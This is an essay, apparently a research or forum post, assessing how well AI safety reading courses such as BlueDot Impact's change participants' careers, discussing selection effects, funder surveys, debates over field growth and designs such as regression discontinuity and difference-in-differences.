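Small changes in the counting rules can change a placement rate even when the outcome is simple. Generation's six-month job placement rate fell from about 81% to 77% when it began excluding fewer of the graduates it had lost touch with. It published both figures and explained the change. BlueDot could explain its own counting in one sentence, as in this example with invented numbers: "Of the 1,000 people who started a course between January and March, we traced 800, and within six months of finishing 150 had started a paid job in AI safety, not counting fellowships or our own grants." Readers could then see that the 150 were 15% of those who started and 19% of those BlueDot traced.

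Since the 2024 follow-up, no organiser of reading courses seems to have published one as detailed. BlueDot Impact's summary of 2023 included testimonials but no count of alumni careers. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, recently published an assessment with a response rate, an estimate for people who did not reply and a full cost per outcome. It had also decided what to measure before it surveyed its alumni. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Chris Clay collected more than 600 profiles of people who had been on nine fellowships, but did not determine how many were still in the field one, two or three years later.

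BlueDot could answer that question for the 2022 round by looking up the same 342 people again, now that nearly five years have passed since the course began. This would show how many of the 123 have stayed in AI safety and how many others entered the field after BlueDot stopped counting.

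## Who applies and who is admitted

People who apply to a course are already unusually likely to work on AI safety. Those counted in its results are even more likely to, because organisers choose among the applicants and many outcome figures leave out anyone who quit or ignored the survey. A course's results can therefore look impressive even if it had no effect on its participants.

BlueDot's analysis of its March 2024 admissions shows some of this. The application ratings predicted little of what participants did on the course, but selection could still do harm.

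### A course with no effect

Suppose that 10,000 people have some interest in AI safety, and that 200 of them will be working in the field in two years whatever happens. An organiser runs a course that has no effect on anyone's career. With invented numbers, the results could look like this.

| Group | People | Working on AI safety two years later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with some interest | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
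| Applied | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Admitted | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Finished the course | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| Finished and answered the survey | 75 | 30 | 40% |

The organiser could truthfully announce that 40% of the graduates who replied work in AI safety. Counting everyone admitted, as BlueDot did for 2022, would remove the effects of drop-out and non-response and lower the figure to 20%. That figure would still depend on who applied and whom the organiser chose.

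Participants start out unusually interested in AI safety. Respondents in 2021 put their chance of pursuing an AI safety career at 57.5% before the course, and 85 of the people who had entered the field by 2024 were already planning to when they applied in 2022. Woodside found that 90% of ML Safety Scholars graduates had some previous contact with effective altruism or AI safety, and 66% had read a book on AI safety.

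People drop out of courses for reasons besides a lack of commitment. Of the 41 students who dropped out of ML Safety Scholars, 13 gave personal, family or health reasons, and the odds of dropping out were about five times as high for women as for men. A survey of graduates therefore over-represents people whose lives went smoothly that summer, who may also find it easier to change career.

### Where the March 2024 participants came from

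About 51% of the people who applied in March 2024, and 60% of those BlueDot admitted, came to the course through a referral. Jones traces 20% of those admitted to the effective altruism community and 15% to the website and advisers of 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to consider careers in AI safety. Another 5% came through AI safety organisations, a fellowship and YouTube channels, and 20% through other referrals. At least a third of those admitted therefore came through networks that were already promoting AI safety work.

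Results differed a lot between sources.

| Source | Applicants admitted | Participants with a high-quality project |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 63% | 30% |
| 80,000 Hours | 58% | 16% |
| LinkedIn adverts | 14% | 0% |

LessWrong is an online forum with many long posts about AI risk. Jones suggests that its users did well because they are used to doing small research projects and writing them up. If so, a course could double its project rate by recruiting more of them, without changing its teaching.

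These percentages may be based on very few people. Jones gives no head counts and says only that BlueDot admitted relatively few people through the adverts. A third of them dropped out and a third missed at most one session, so there may have been only three, six or nine of them. If there were nine, and each had the round's typical 15% chance of producing a high-quality project, there would be a 23% chance that none of them did. The 30% for LessWrong could likewise be three people out of ten.

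The admission rate also affects how good a source looks. BlueDot admitted only 15% of applicants who came through the YouTube channel Rational Animations, but 45% of those it admitted missed at most one session, the highest share from any source. The channel may attract unusually keen people, but BlueDot was also more selective with these applicants than with those from LessWrong.

BlueDot changed its adverts in June 2024 and got better results. Jones reports that LinkedIn adverts cost about £76 per application and £228 per admitted applicant, which implies that BlueDot admitted about a third of the people who applied through them. Reddit adverts cost over £1,500 per application, and BlueDot admitted nobody who applied through them.

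A costly advert may be worth buying if it reaches people who would not otherwise find the field. BlueDot expected to spend £550 per student in 2024. If the £228 came on top of that, a participant recruited through LinkedIn would cost about 1.4 times as much as one who came through a friend. The advert would be worth the money if the course were at least 1.4 times as likely to cause the LinkedIn recruit to enter the field as the friend's recruit. That seems quite possible, because someone with friends in AI safety has other ways in. Project rates by source are not enough to tell, because they show only how well people did and not what they would have done without the course.

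### What the application ratings predicted

BlueDot based most of its admission decisions on answers to three open questions on the application form. An AI model helped score the answers, and staff then read each application and rated it on a five-step scale from "strong no" to "strong yes". Staff usually admitted people rated "weak yes" or "strong yes", along with some rated "neutral". Jones compared the top-rated participants with everyone else on the course.

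| Outcome, March 2024 | "Strong yes" | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Singled out by a facilitator as promising | 11% | 5% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |

Only the difference in facilitators' recommendations was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and it is fairly weak evidence that the ratings were useful. Even if the ratings predicted nothing, three independent comparisons would have about a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result. Facilitators may also have favoured the same traits as the application reviewers, such as confidence and fluent English, without either group identifying who would do useful work.

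The project result is not strong evidence that the ratings were useless, either. If the two groups were the same size, a p-value of 0.04 for 11% against 5% implies a sample of about 350 people. The two-point difference in projects would then have a margin of error of about seven points either way, so top-rated applicants could have been anywhere from nine points more likely to produce good work to five points less likely.

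Jones also compared "strong" participants with the rest. BlueDot called a participant strong if they submitted a high-quality project, if a facilitator singled them out, or if their application had received a "strong yes", so the comparison is partly circular. People rated "neutral" made up 25% of the course but only 20% of strong participants, which Jones took as a sign that the process had some predictive power.

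Ratings that don't predict performance could produce the same pattern. Suppose BlueDot admits 25 people rated "strong yes", 50 rated "weak yes" and 25 rated "neutral", and 16% of each group impress a judge or facilitator. All 25 people rated "strong yes" count as strong participants by definition, along with eight rated "weak yes" and four rated "neutral". Neutral applicants would then be 4 of 37 strong participants, or 11%, although they did just as well as everyone else.

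Career stage was more clearly related to project quality than the ratings were. Among PhD students, 27% submitted high-quality projects, compared with 6% of postdocs and professors. The professors presumably knew at least as much about research, so the gap is probably because PhD students had more free time and may have been able to use part of a thesis for the project.

Jones planned to start favouring PhD students in admissions, which would raise the share of participants who submit high-quality projects even if the teaching stayed the same. For example, if 27% of PhD students and 12% of other participants submitted high-quality projects, increasing the share of PhD students in an intake from 10% to 30% would raise the overall rate from 13.5% to 16.5%.

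### Why a useful score can look useless

BlueDot could compare ratings with results only for people it had admitted, which creates a problem called *restriction of range*. A score may separate good applicants from bad ones quite well, but an organiser who has turned away the low scorers will find little difference among those left.

Jessica McCurdy and Thomas Woodside encountered this problem at Yale, where they helped run an introductory fellowship on effective altruism with a similar format to the AI safety courses. They noticed that a couple of people they had almost rejected later became extremely involved in the student group. They then compared interview scores with later involvement for four intakes and found correlations of −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. A commenter replied that height is not closely related to pay among NBA players, but teams are not making a mistake by hiring tall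 people.

Admitting only the highest-scoring applicants can greatly weaken the correlation between application scores and later success. Suppose that both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants. If an organiser admits the top 30% by score, the correlation among those admitted falls to about 0.28. With about 15 fellows, as in most of the Yale intakes, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so organisers could not have reliably detected a correlation of 0.28 from any single intake.

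McCurdy and Woodside interviewed 22 people in the two spring intakes and admitted most of them, so the range of interview scores was not very restricted, yet the scores still predicted nothing. But everyone they interviewed had already filled in a form, done some reading and turned up for the interview. The interview may have added little because these steps had already put off the least interested people.

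MATS, a research fellowship with many more applicants, has examined both groups. Its *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026) covers a round with about 2,200 applicants, of whom about 600 passed an initial scoring stage and went to individual research teams for review. The analysis measures how often the initial score ranks a randomly chosen applicant whom a team wanted above one whom no team wanted, which guessing would do 50% of the time. On the main research track, the score did so 82% of the time among all applicants, but only 68% among those who had passed the scoring stage.

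The 82% makes the score look more accurate than it is, because most people who failed the scoring stage never reached a team that could have wanted them. The 68% makes it look less accurate than it is because of restriction of range, meaning that it covers a narrower spread of scores. MATS also let 14 people through because of their results on a coding test. Teams wanted five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had passed in the normal way. These groups are small, but they suggest that MATS was turning away some people who were better than those it only just let through.

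Predicting who will do well on a programme is harder than predicting whom a team will choose. According to MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026), information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the round. MATS concludes that applications can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking those near the top is largely guesswork. BlueDot is unlikely to do much better with three short written answers.

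### The applicants BlueDot turned away

Jones looked up a few rejected applicants from the March 2024 round and concluded that BlueDot probably should have accepted them. Their applications had shown strong skills, and their LinkedIn profiles suggested that they had since entered AI safety or were seriously trying to.

Jones tested the ratings against projects, attendance and facilitators' opinions, but not against careers. BlueDot's choice of applicants may therefore still explain some of its alumni's career success, even if its ratings predict performance on the course poorly. The application form asks about career plans, and a person with a definite plan to work on AI safety may well carry it out even if they are too busy to finish a project. BlueDot Impact's *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications* (2024) reports that 54% of the people rejected from the June round had been too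 vague about how they would use the course in a high-impact career. Staff had not used this category when making decisions, but the figure suggests that definite plans count for a lot.

Admitting applicants at random would not solve the problem either, because the people who apply are already unusual. In the invented example, 10% of a randomly admitted group would work on AI safety even without the course, compared with about 1% of the people who never applied.

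The other explanation is that motivated people enter the field with or without a place on the course. The spot checks fit this, but Jones does not say how many people they covered or how many of them had made progress. If five out of 500 rejected applicants had entered the field, the course would look far more important than if 150 had. Rejected applicants may also have benefited from BlueDot's work, since they could read the same materials online or join a local group that used them.

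The experience at Yale suggests the opposite. McCurdy and Woodside knew of only about three rejected applicants who had ever become involved in their group, and all of them had reapplied and completed the fellowship. However, people may not want to join a group that has just rejected them, whereas a rejection from BlueDot does not stop anyone from applying for a job elsewhere.

Motivation probably explains a good part of the careers that BlueDot reports. Applicants' interest in AI safety is well documented, so motivation could explain these careers even if BlueDot's ratings of applicants were pure noise. Noisy ratings would also make rejected applicants more similar to admitted ones, and so more useful as a comparison group.

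### Choosing people who need the course least

BlueDot Impact now openly selects for people who have started to move into the field. For its *AGI Strategy* course, it wants applicants who are "already taking action", for instance by applying for roles, building things or talking to people who work on AI safety. It sends those who have not yet thought seriously about the risks to a two-hour course they can take alone. For *Frontier AI Governance*, BlueDot looks for people with a good chance of joining the institutions that govern AI, and it rejects about 75% of applicants. It may turn down graduates of *AGI Strategy* whose main next step is to take another course.

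BlueDot's invented examples of strong applications for its 2024 alignment course include a Google employee who has just joined a safety team and a DeepMind researcher who will be contributing to alignment projects. Both might learn a lot and do better work afterwards, but they are already in the field, so the course could not be the reason they entered it.

The next table shows what an organiser might get from filling 100 places with each of three kinds of applicant. The numbers are again invented.

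| 100 participants who are | In the field without the course | In the field with it | Added by the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already applying for AI safety jobs | 80 | 84 | 4 |
| Interested, but without a clear plan | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| Curious about AI in general | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Choosing the job applicants gives the highest placement rate, but choosing the people without a clear plan adds three times as many people to the field. Of the 100 job applicants, 80 would have entered the field without the course, so it could make a difference for only 20. BlueDot still needs to select applicants because people with only a general curiosity about AI would rarely act on what they learned, as the last row shows.

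Admitting the most committed people could make sense if the course gets them into work sooner. If each added career lasts ten years, admitting the job applicants would add more years of work to the field than admitting the people without a plan only if the course saved everyone who would have entered anyway at least 16 months. With five-year careers, the threshold is eight months. The MATS alumni survey suggests a saving of six weeks, well below both.

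Committed participants may also improve the course for others. McCurdy and Woodside were originally selective partly because fellows who attended poorly could set a bad example. BlueDot uses the application to judge how someone will behave in a discussion of six to eight people. But a person can be prepared and talkative without having a career plan, so an organiser could select for good participants without selecting for career plans. The form could also ask applicants what they will do if they don't get a place. Some would exaggerate how much they needed the course, but the answers would help BlueDot recognise people who were going to enter the field anyway and report their results separately.

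## Funder surveys of people already in the field

A funder can survey people who already work in the field and ask what brought them there, rather than track a course's alumni over time. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, did this in 2020 and 2023. The 2020 survey came too early to cover the Cambridge course or its successors. In 2023, five of the 329 respondents put the online course among the four biggest influences on their careers. That result is compatible with the course having 123 alumni in the field from its 2022 round alone, although five seems low by comparison.

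In these surveys, the same people judge all the programmes a funder pays for, so the funder can compare a course with a student group or a book. It may also hear about influences that nobody had thought to evaluate. But nearly everyone who answers is a success story, as Rose acknowledges about the 2020 survey in *Introduction & Takeaways*. If a course drew 10 people into the field and put off 20 others, the funder would hear only from the 10.

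### The 2020 survey

Open Philanthropy surveyed people doing, or interested in, "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the long-run future and often concerns risks from AI or biology. It asked well-connected advisers to recommend people with especially valuable careers ahead of them. As a rough guide, advisers were to recommend someone if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep that person in the field. Some advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about.

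Rose reports that 217 of the 242 people invited (90%) replied, compared with about half of the participants EA Cambridge surveyed in 2021. That response rate is impressive for a survey that took around three hours, though respondents received $200. It doesn't make the sample representative, because the advisers could recommend only people they knew.

Respondents first listed anything since their early teens that had increased their expected positive impact on the world, compared with peers of similar ability and background, and then chose the four most important items. The answers ranged from medical school to a generally altruistic mindset. Open Philanthropy could match only about 38% of the 867 items to a specific person, organisation, publication or discussion group.

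Respondents then rated 34 named influences. An influence gained one point for each person it had slightly helped, three for each it had helped and ten for each it had helped a lot. It lost the same amounts for hindering people. Staff also calculated scores that gave more weight to respondents whose careers they and their advisers considered most valuable.

A reading course's score would depend a lot on the measure used. A course that slightly helped ten people would get ten points, the same as a workshop that helped one person a lot. In a count of top-four influences, the workshop would get one mention and the course none.

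Showing people a list of names also changed their answers. In a sample of 50, about a fifth named an organisation, publication or group among their top four influences, then ranked a different one above it once they had seen the list. Open Philanthropy came first or second on the measures that used the list, but only 13th or 15th when respondents named influences without it. Rose suspects that some people who are asked whether an organisation helped them really answer whether they like it. These respondents also knew that a major funder would see their names.

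Most of the influences in the survey dated from 2015 to 2018, before the Cambridge course existed. The closest thing to a reading course in the published results is a few groups on particular topics, including an AI safety reading group. Rose counted these together with local effective altruism groups. University groups received 64% of the points given to all groups, or 76% with the career weights. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 44%, or 53% with the weights.

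The Cambridge group in those results, EA Cambridge, launched the reading course a few months after the survey. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, and some said organising was an important part of how the group affected them. Leading discussions may therefore change people's careers more than attending them does. An evaluation that follows only a course's participants would miss any such effect on its facilitators.

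An open survey from the same year, with about ten times as many participants, gives some reassurance about the sample, because 80,000 Hours and local groups came near the top in both surveys. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 38.7% of respondents named personal contacts among the largest influences on their ability to do good, 37.1% named the 80,000 Hours website and 25.6% named effective altruism groups.

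### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy repeated the survey in 2023, and Bergal (2026) published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds BlueDot, and wrote the post to persuade more people to take up *capacity-building*, which means increasing the number and skill of people working on a problem. The respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included staff at AI companies and safety organisations, and promising people early in their careers.

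The table shows how many of the 329 respondents named selected influences among their top four, without seeing a list.

| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
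| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. This is decent evidence that the team funds things that people in the field consider important to their careers, but not that its grants brought those respondents into the field. Some organisations would have run the same programmes with other money, and some respondents would have found another way in.

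Bergal gives several reasons for caution. The team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves. If one such organisation had supplied 30 of the 329 names and half of those people credited it, those 15 people alone would have given it a share of nearly 5%. Respondents also knew the survey came from Open Philanthropy, so they may have had its grantees in mind. Staff sorted the answers by hand into categories that Bergal calls somewhat subjective.

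The results also mainly reflect what influenced people between 2020 and 2022, and Bergal advises against treating them as current. Many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, whereas Bergal thinks people now more often encounter AI safety directly. Courses could well matter more today than they did then, and 80,000 Hours or a university's effective altruism group could matter less.

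Even for that period, five mentions are too few for fine comparisons. If the respondents had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the course's share would be about 0.5% to 3.5%. MATS received six mentions, but a difference of one is no reason to think it influenced more people than the reading course did.

### Five mentions and 20 careers

A course can have a high success rate among its alumni and still account for a small share of the field. Take BlueDot's 2022 round, with 342 offers, 123 people in the field two years later and at most 20 careers credited to the course, and suppose that the whole field consisted of 1,000 people. Then:

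Alumni who work in the field: 123 ÷ 342 = 36%

People in the field who are alumni: 123 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 12%

People in the field because of the course: 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2%

If only those 20 people named the course among their top four influences, its share in a survey of the field would be 2%, the same as in the 2023 survey. The match is partly luck, because the real survey also covered people who work on other catastrophic risks, and its respondents may have taken an earlier round of the course.

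The 2% does not confirm BlueDot's estimate of 20 careers, either. The course might have caused only five, and another 15 people might have credited it even though they would have entered the field anyway. Or it might have caused 40, and half of those people named four other things instead of the course.

Most alumni in the field already wanted to work on AI safety when they applied to the course, so they had good reason to name an earlier influence instead, such as a friend, a book or a student group. That influence might displace the course from a top-four list even if the course got them a job a year sooner.

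The timing also puts the course at a disadvantage. In 2020 Rose estimated that people often took two to four years to go from first hearing about effective altruism and related ideas to being involved enough for an adviser to recommend them. By that estimate, many people who first heard about AI safety on the 2022 course would still have been unknown to the funder in 2023.

A better survey would ask everyone whether they had taken the course, and then how likely they would be to work in the field if they hadn't. If five people named the course as a top influence, they would be about one in eight of the alumni in the field if 40 of the 329 respondents had taken it, but almost all of them if only six had. Bergal's table is consistent with both. The question about likelihood is harder to answer accurately, but it would detect a course that made many people slightly more likely to work in the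 field.

### When a student group runs the course

The 25% for university groups probably includes some people who took an AI safety reading course. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, joined an AI Safety Fundamentals reading group run by Harvard's student AI safety group. He made most of his close friends there, and told Bergal that without the Harvard group he would probably have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do. Someone with that history would probably name the group in a survey, and the online course would get no credit, although its organisers had developed the curriculum.

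It is hard to say how much credit the curriculum deserves. Kaufman talked mainly about being around clever people who planned careers in AI safety, and the group might have attracted them with a different reading list. But a student group needs something to do each week, and a ready-made course makes a group much easier to start. Both were necessary if the group would have folded without the curriculum and nobody would have read the curriculum without the group.

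"University group" is also a whole category, while the online course is a single programme. In 2020, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44 of the university groups' 64 percentage points, or about 69%. If the 82 mentions in 2023 followed the same pattern, those four universities would have received about 56, an average of 14 each, leaving 26 for all other university groups. The course's five mentions would then be fewer than Harvard's but more than most universities'. The counts don't measure value for money because they leave out what each group or programme cost.

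A top-four list can also leave out important influences. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, completed the first AI Safety Fundamentals course but did not mention it when listing seven important influences for Bergal. Kidd listed an online reading group run by MATS fifth, and said that it led to the research phase of the fellowship, "which kicked off my career". A limit of four answers would have left out that reading group as well.

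Bergal chose the people for these testimonials and calls the selection partly cherry-picked. The testimonials illustrate how a survey can fail to record credit, but not how often this happens.

### How funders use the answers

Rose describes the 2020 results as one of many kinds of evidence behind grants. Open Philanthropy published only the top ten scorers on each measure, because it worried that people would judge low-scoring organisations too harshly on weak evidence. People could ask to see a private version with fuller results. Open Philanthropy's reported internal evaluations of MATS are also private, so outsiders can't tell how much a funder learned from these surveys or what else it considered.

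Open Philanthropy has quickly increased its grants to BlueDot. After a first grant in July 2023, it recommended about $5 million over two years in August 2024, according to its *BlueDot Impact General Support* (2024). In 2025 it recommended a further $25.6 million over three years, as listed by Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's advice. This raised the yearly average from $2.5 million to about $8.5 million. The brief public descriptions of the 2024 and 2025 grants state what BlueDot does but don't mention the evidence that persuaded the funder.

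A funder could still work out what a grant of that size has to achieve. If it would pay $200,000 for each additional career in AI safety, as much as BlueDot's largest career grants, the $25.6 million would need to produce

25,600,000 ÷ 200,000 = 128 careers.

If BlueDot brought 128 more people into a field of about 2,500, they would make up about 5% of the total. A new survey of 329 people should then include about 16 of them. If most of those 16 named BlueDot, the difference from 2023, when five respondents did, would be fairly clear. The 2023 results mainly cover influences up to 2022, so they cannot show whether BlueDot has used its larger budget well.

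Coefficient Giving may eventually ask for more consistent evidence. Its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes an open call that drew 474 applications from organisations that help people into high-impact careers. The team running the call awarded about $13 million to 28 of them. The team found that applicants monitored their outcomes in very different ways, and said it was "considering an internal project" to set and share clearer standards. One of the grants pays for an effort to measure the long-term effects of a fellowship that places economists in government institutions.

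The standards will probably not come soon, because Open Philanthropy had already used almost the same words by mid-2025, after an open call for organisations that promote effective giving. The 2026 statement also comes from the Effective Giving & Careers team, not from Bergal's team, which ran the surveys and funds BlueDot. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, so a reporting standard it adopted would have much more influence on AI safety courses.

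### Whether a bigger field has been a good thing

Bergal's case for capacity-building starts from the argument that a person who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety has nearly doubled their own impact. This holds only if the friend's work does good, and several commenters on Bergal's post doubted that the field's growth had been good overall.

One commenter argued that earlier efforts to get people working on catastrophic risks had helped lead to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter thought capacity-building has probably done far more harm than good if those companies count as its results, but was unsure whether they should.

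Another commenter, Habryka, replied that anyone who defines the costs this broadly must define the benefits as broadly. The same movement produced people with a long public record of worrying about AI, whom others now consult about what to do. Habryka thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI, but also found it plausible that the overall effect had been negative. Bergal's best guess is that the work has been very positive on balance, even counting serious harms such as the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

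The funder surveys cannot resolve this because their scoring assumes an answer. OpenAI scored well on the weighted measures in 2020, mainly because its employees had high weights and said that working there had increased their positive impact. Someone who thinks OpenAI has made AI more dangerous would subtract those points.

A narrower worry is that programmes train people who then work on making AI more capable. One commenter used invented numbers to argue that this is not too worrying. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a programme that adds 500 to each group lowers the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter thought an even split was very pessimistic for MATS, where 78% of surveyed alumni were working on alignment or control, or researching alignment independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities.

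A commenter from MATS later put the ratio of alumni in safety jobs to those in capabilities jobs at 8:1. At that ratio, the programme does net harm only if one person working on capabilities does more damage than eight people working on safety can offset. The commenter thought that one typical safety researcher probably makes up for about 100 capabilities researchers, in which case the programme's benefits would far outweigh its harms. That estimate is a judgement that can't be tested with the job data.

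The argument also assumes that safety work makes AI safer. Another commenter pointed out that some of it may only make current models reliable enough for companies to deploy them more widely, without helping to control much more capable ones. On that view, some people counted on the safety side of the ratio should be counted on the other side.

Habryka preferred to judge programmes by where they send people. In Habryka's view, the worst largely send people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, while the best put them in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. BlueDot could make this easier to judge by publishing how many of its alumni at AI companies work on safety, on capabilities and on neither.

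Some commenters accepted that adding people to the field had helped in the past but questioned whether recruiting beginners still made sense. One, who expected very capable AI by 2028, thought perhaps half of the people who started studying AI safety in the next year would never become as good at research as AI systems. This commenter would already spend less on the early stages of recruitment, which include reading courses.

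Someone replying to a similar question said that people, even some university students, often go from first getting involved to doing useful work in less than a year. Someone else argued that very little of the field's impact comes from research, and that it matters more to help people understand the risks and what might reduce them. Course organisers could measure how long participants take to start doing useful work. If it still takes the two to four years that Rose estimated in 2020, someone who starts a course in December 2026 will start doing useful work between late 2028 and late 2030, which is too late on that commenter's forecast. If it takes less than a year, even a funder who shares the forecast has reason to keep paying for courses.

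## Comparison groups and randomised trials

No organiser of AI safety reading courses seems to have published a comparison between participants and similar people who did not take the course. BlueDot Impact could make one from its admissions records without running a new course. Detecting an effect as small as the 20 careers BlueDot claims for its 2022 round would take about 1,000 people in each group. That round turned away too few applicants, but recent rounds may be large enough. A conference committee and an animal charity have tried studies of this kind, and both lost many people before the follow-up survey.

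### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited the published evidence of 17 talent programmes. Thomas-Walters used AI to find and extract the programmes' claims, then checked every figure against the live page.

| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, follow-up of rejected applicants or randomisation | 0 |
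| Outcome measures chosen before a round ran | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

Most of the 17 are research fellowships, such as MATS and LASR Labs, and BlueDot is the only one known mainly for reading courses. Thomas-Walters uses BlueDot's claim about 25% of graduates as an example of a wider pattern in which the best-funded organisations publish the fewest details.

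Two of Thomas-Walters's general criticisms fit BlueDot less well. The first is that every programme rejects a large majority of its applicants and so has a ready-made comparison group, but BlueDot rejected only 24% in 2022. The second is that programmes which discuss their counterfactual impact all rely on participants' own reports. BlueDot's follow-up of the 2022 round also used the career plans people had described before the course, which are better evidence than memories but cannot replace a comparison group.

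BlueDot does not seem to have replied publicly, and nobody in the discussion pointed to a comparison group that Thomas-Walters had missed. ML4Good, the bootcamp organiser, responded by publishing its impact assessment and said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next round.

### Applicants who just missed a place

The easiest study to run would compare *near-miss applicants*, who fell just short of admission, with applicants who were only just admitted. BlueDot would take both groups from a past round and check, on the same date, whether each person was working on AI safety. It would need their names, ratings and admission decisions, and a rule for what counts as such work. Nobody would have to answer a survey or give up a place.

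The comparison assumes that the two groups would have had similar careers if neither had taken the course. The noise in BlueDot's application ratings makes this more plausible, because luck will have decided whether many applicants were admitted. But staff admitted only some of the people they rated "neutral". If they chose the ones with definite career plans, those people would have done better even without the course, and the comparison would overstate its effect.

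Rejected applicants can also get much the same course by reapplying, joining a local group or reading the curriculum online. Suppose that the course raises a person's chance of working on AI safety by six percentage points, that everyone admitted takes it, and that a fifth of those rejected take an equivalent course. The study would then find a difference of

6 × (100% − 20%) = 4.8 points.

An organiser who asked rejected applicants what they did next could correct for this. Solitary reading is harder to correct for, because someone who read half the curriculum alone has had part of the course. Rejection could also discourage people who would otherwise have entered the field, making the course look more effective than it is.

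People who were offered a place but declined it are another possible comparison group. They passed the same selection process as participants, but some will have declined because they had just found a job in AI safety and others because they had lost interest.

*Regression discontinuity* is a more careful version of the near-miss study, and the one Thomas-Walters recommends. Suppose BlueDot scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 60. Two years later, the share working on AI safety rises steadily with the score, from 10% of people who scored 40 to 20% of those just below 60. It then jumps to 26% at 60 and continues rising at the same rate. This six-point jump is the estimated effect of the course. Comparing people who scored in the fifties with those who scored in the sixties would give about 17.5% and 28.5%, a difference of 11 points. Five of those points would come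 from the second group being stronger applicants.

This design needs a fine-grained score and a firm cutoff. BlueDot's staff used a five-step scale and some discretion, so an evaluator would have to check whether the scores from its AI model were detailed enough. If the chance of admission rose from 30% to 80% at the cutoff, and the share of applicants working in the field rose by three percentage points, the estimated effect of admission would be 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 percentage points. The method fails if staff raise favoured applicants' scores to get them over the cutoff, because applicants just above it would then differ from those just below.

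Regression discontinuity also needs a lot of applicants, because admission depends on score and the analysis has to separate the effects of the two. If scores are spread evenly and the cutoff is in the middle, it needs about four times as many applicants as a randomised trial to give an equally precise estimate.

Both designs measure the effect on borderline applicants. A commenter who had rated hundreds of applicants for AI safety programmes objected that the best three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. When someone else raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. A study of borderline applicants would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but would be a weaker guide to whether the programme should exist.

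### Comparing changes over time

An evaluator with no admissions scores can compare how much two groups change. This is called *difference-in-differences*, and it requires the same information about participants and non-participants before and after the course. If the share of participants in the field rises from 5% to 36%, and the share of non-participants rises from 5% to 20%, the estimated effect is

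(36 − 5) − (20 − 5) = 16 points.

The calculation assumes that without the course both groups would have changed by the same amount. This is unlikely for a reading course, since many people sign up because they are about to look for a job in AI safety. Subtracting the starting point does little to correct for this when almost nobody in either group has entered the field yet. The method suits outcomes on which people differ at the start, such as hours spent on AI safety each week.

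Fodor and Tidmarsh's *Case control survey of EAGx attendees* (2024) used this design to study an effective altruism conference in Melbourne in September 2023. EAGx conferences are independently organised with support from the Centre for Effective Altruism. The researchers surveyed people who were about to attend and a comparison group recruited mainly through a mailing list and Facebook, then surveyed both groups again six months later. They asked about past behaviour and present attitudes, and avoided asking whether the conference had helped.

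| | Attendees | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the first survey | 65 | 69 |
| Answered both surveys | 38 | 40 |
| Events attended in the previous six months | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Friends in the movement | 12.9 | 4.9 |
| Donations in the previous six months (Australian dollars) | 839 | 2,430 |

The last three rows are averages from the first survey. The groups differed clearly before the conference began, perhaps because the comparison group included more professionals and fewer students. Only 14% of attendees and roughly 3% of the others the researchers tried to reach answered both surveys.

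Of the 20 numerical measures, only donations changed by significantly different amounts in the two groups. They rose by $43 among attendees and fell by $1,263 in the comparison group. Fodor and Tidmarsh did not believe this result, because many Australians donate just before the tax year ends in June, and a September survey would include those gifts but one the following March would not. Leaving out three apparent annual donors reduced the difference from $1,306 to $341, which was no longer significant.

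The study is reasonable evidence against large changes in the average attendee, but it could easily have missed small ones. A commenter calculated that it had only a 22.8% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 points on the survey's scales, and would have needed about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance. The researchers argued that their survey could have detected an effect, since it had detected the differences between the groups at the start. But those differences were much larger than a weekend conference is likely to cause. Attendees started with more than twice as many friends in the movement as the other group.

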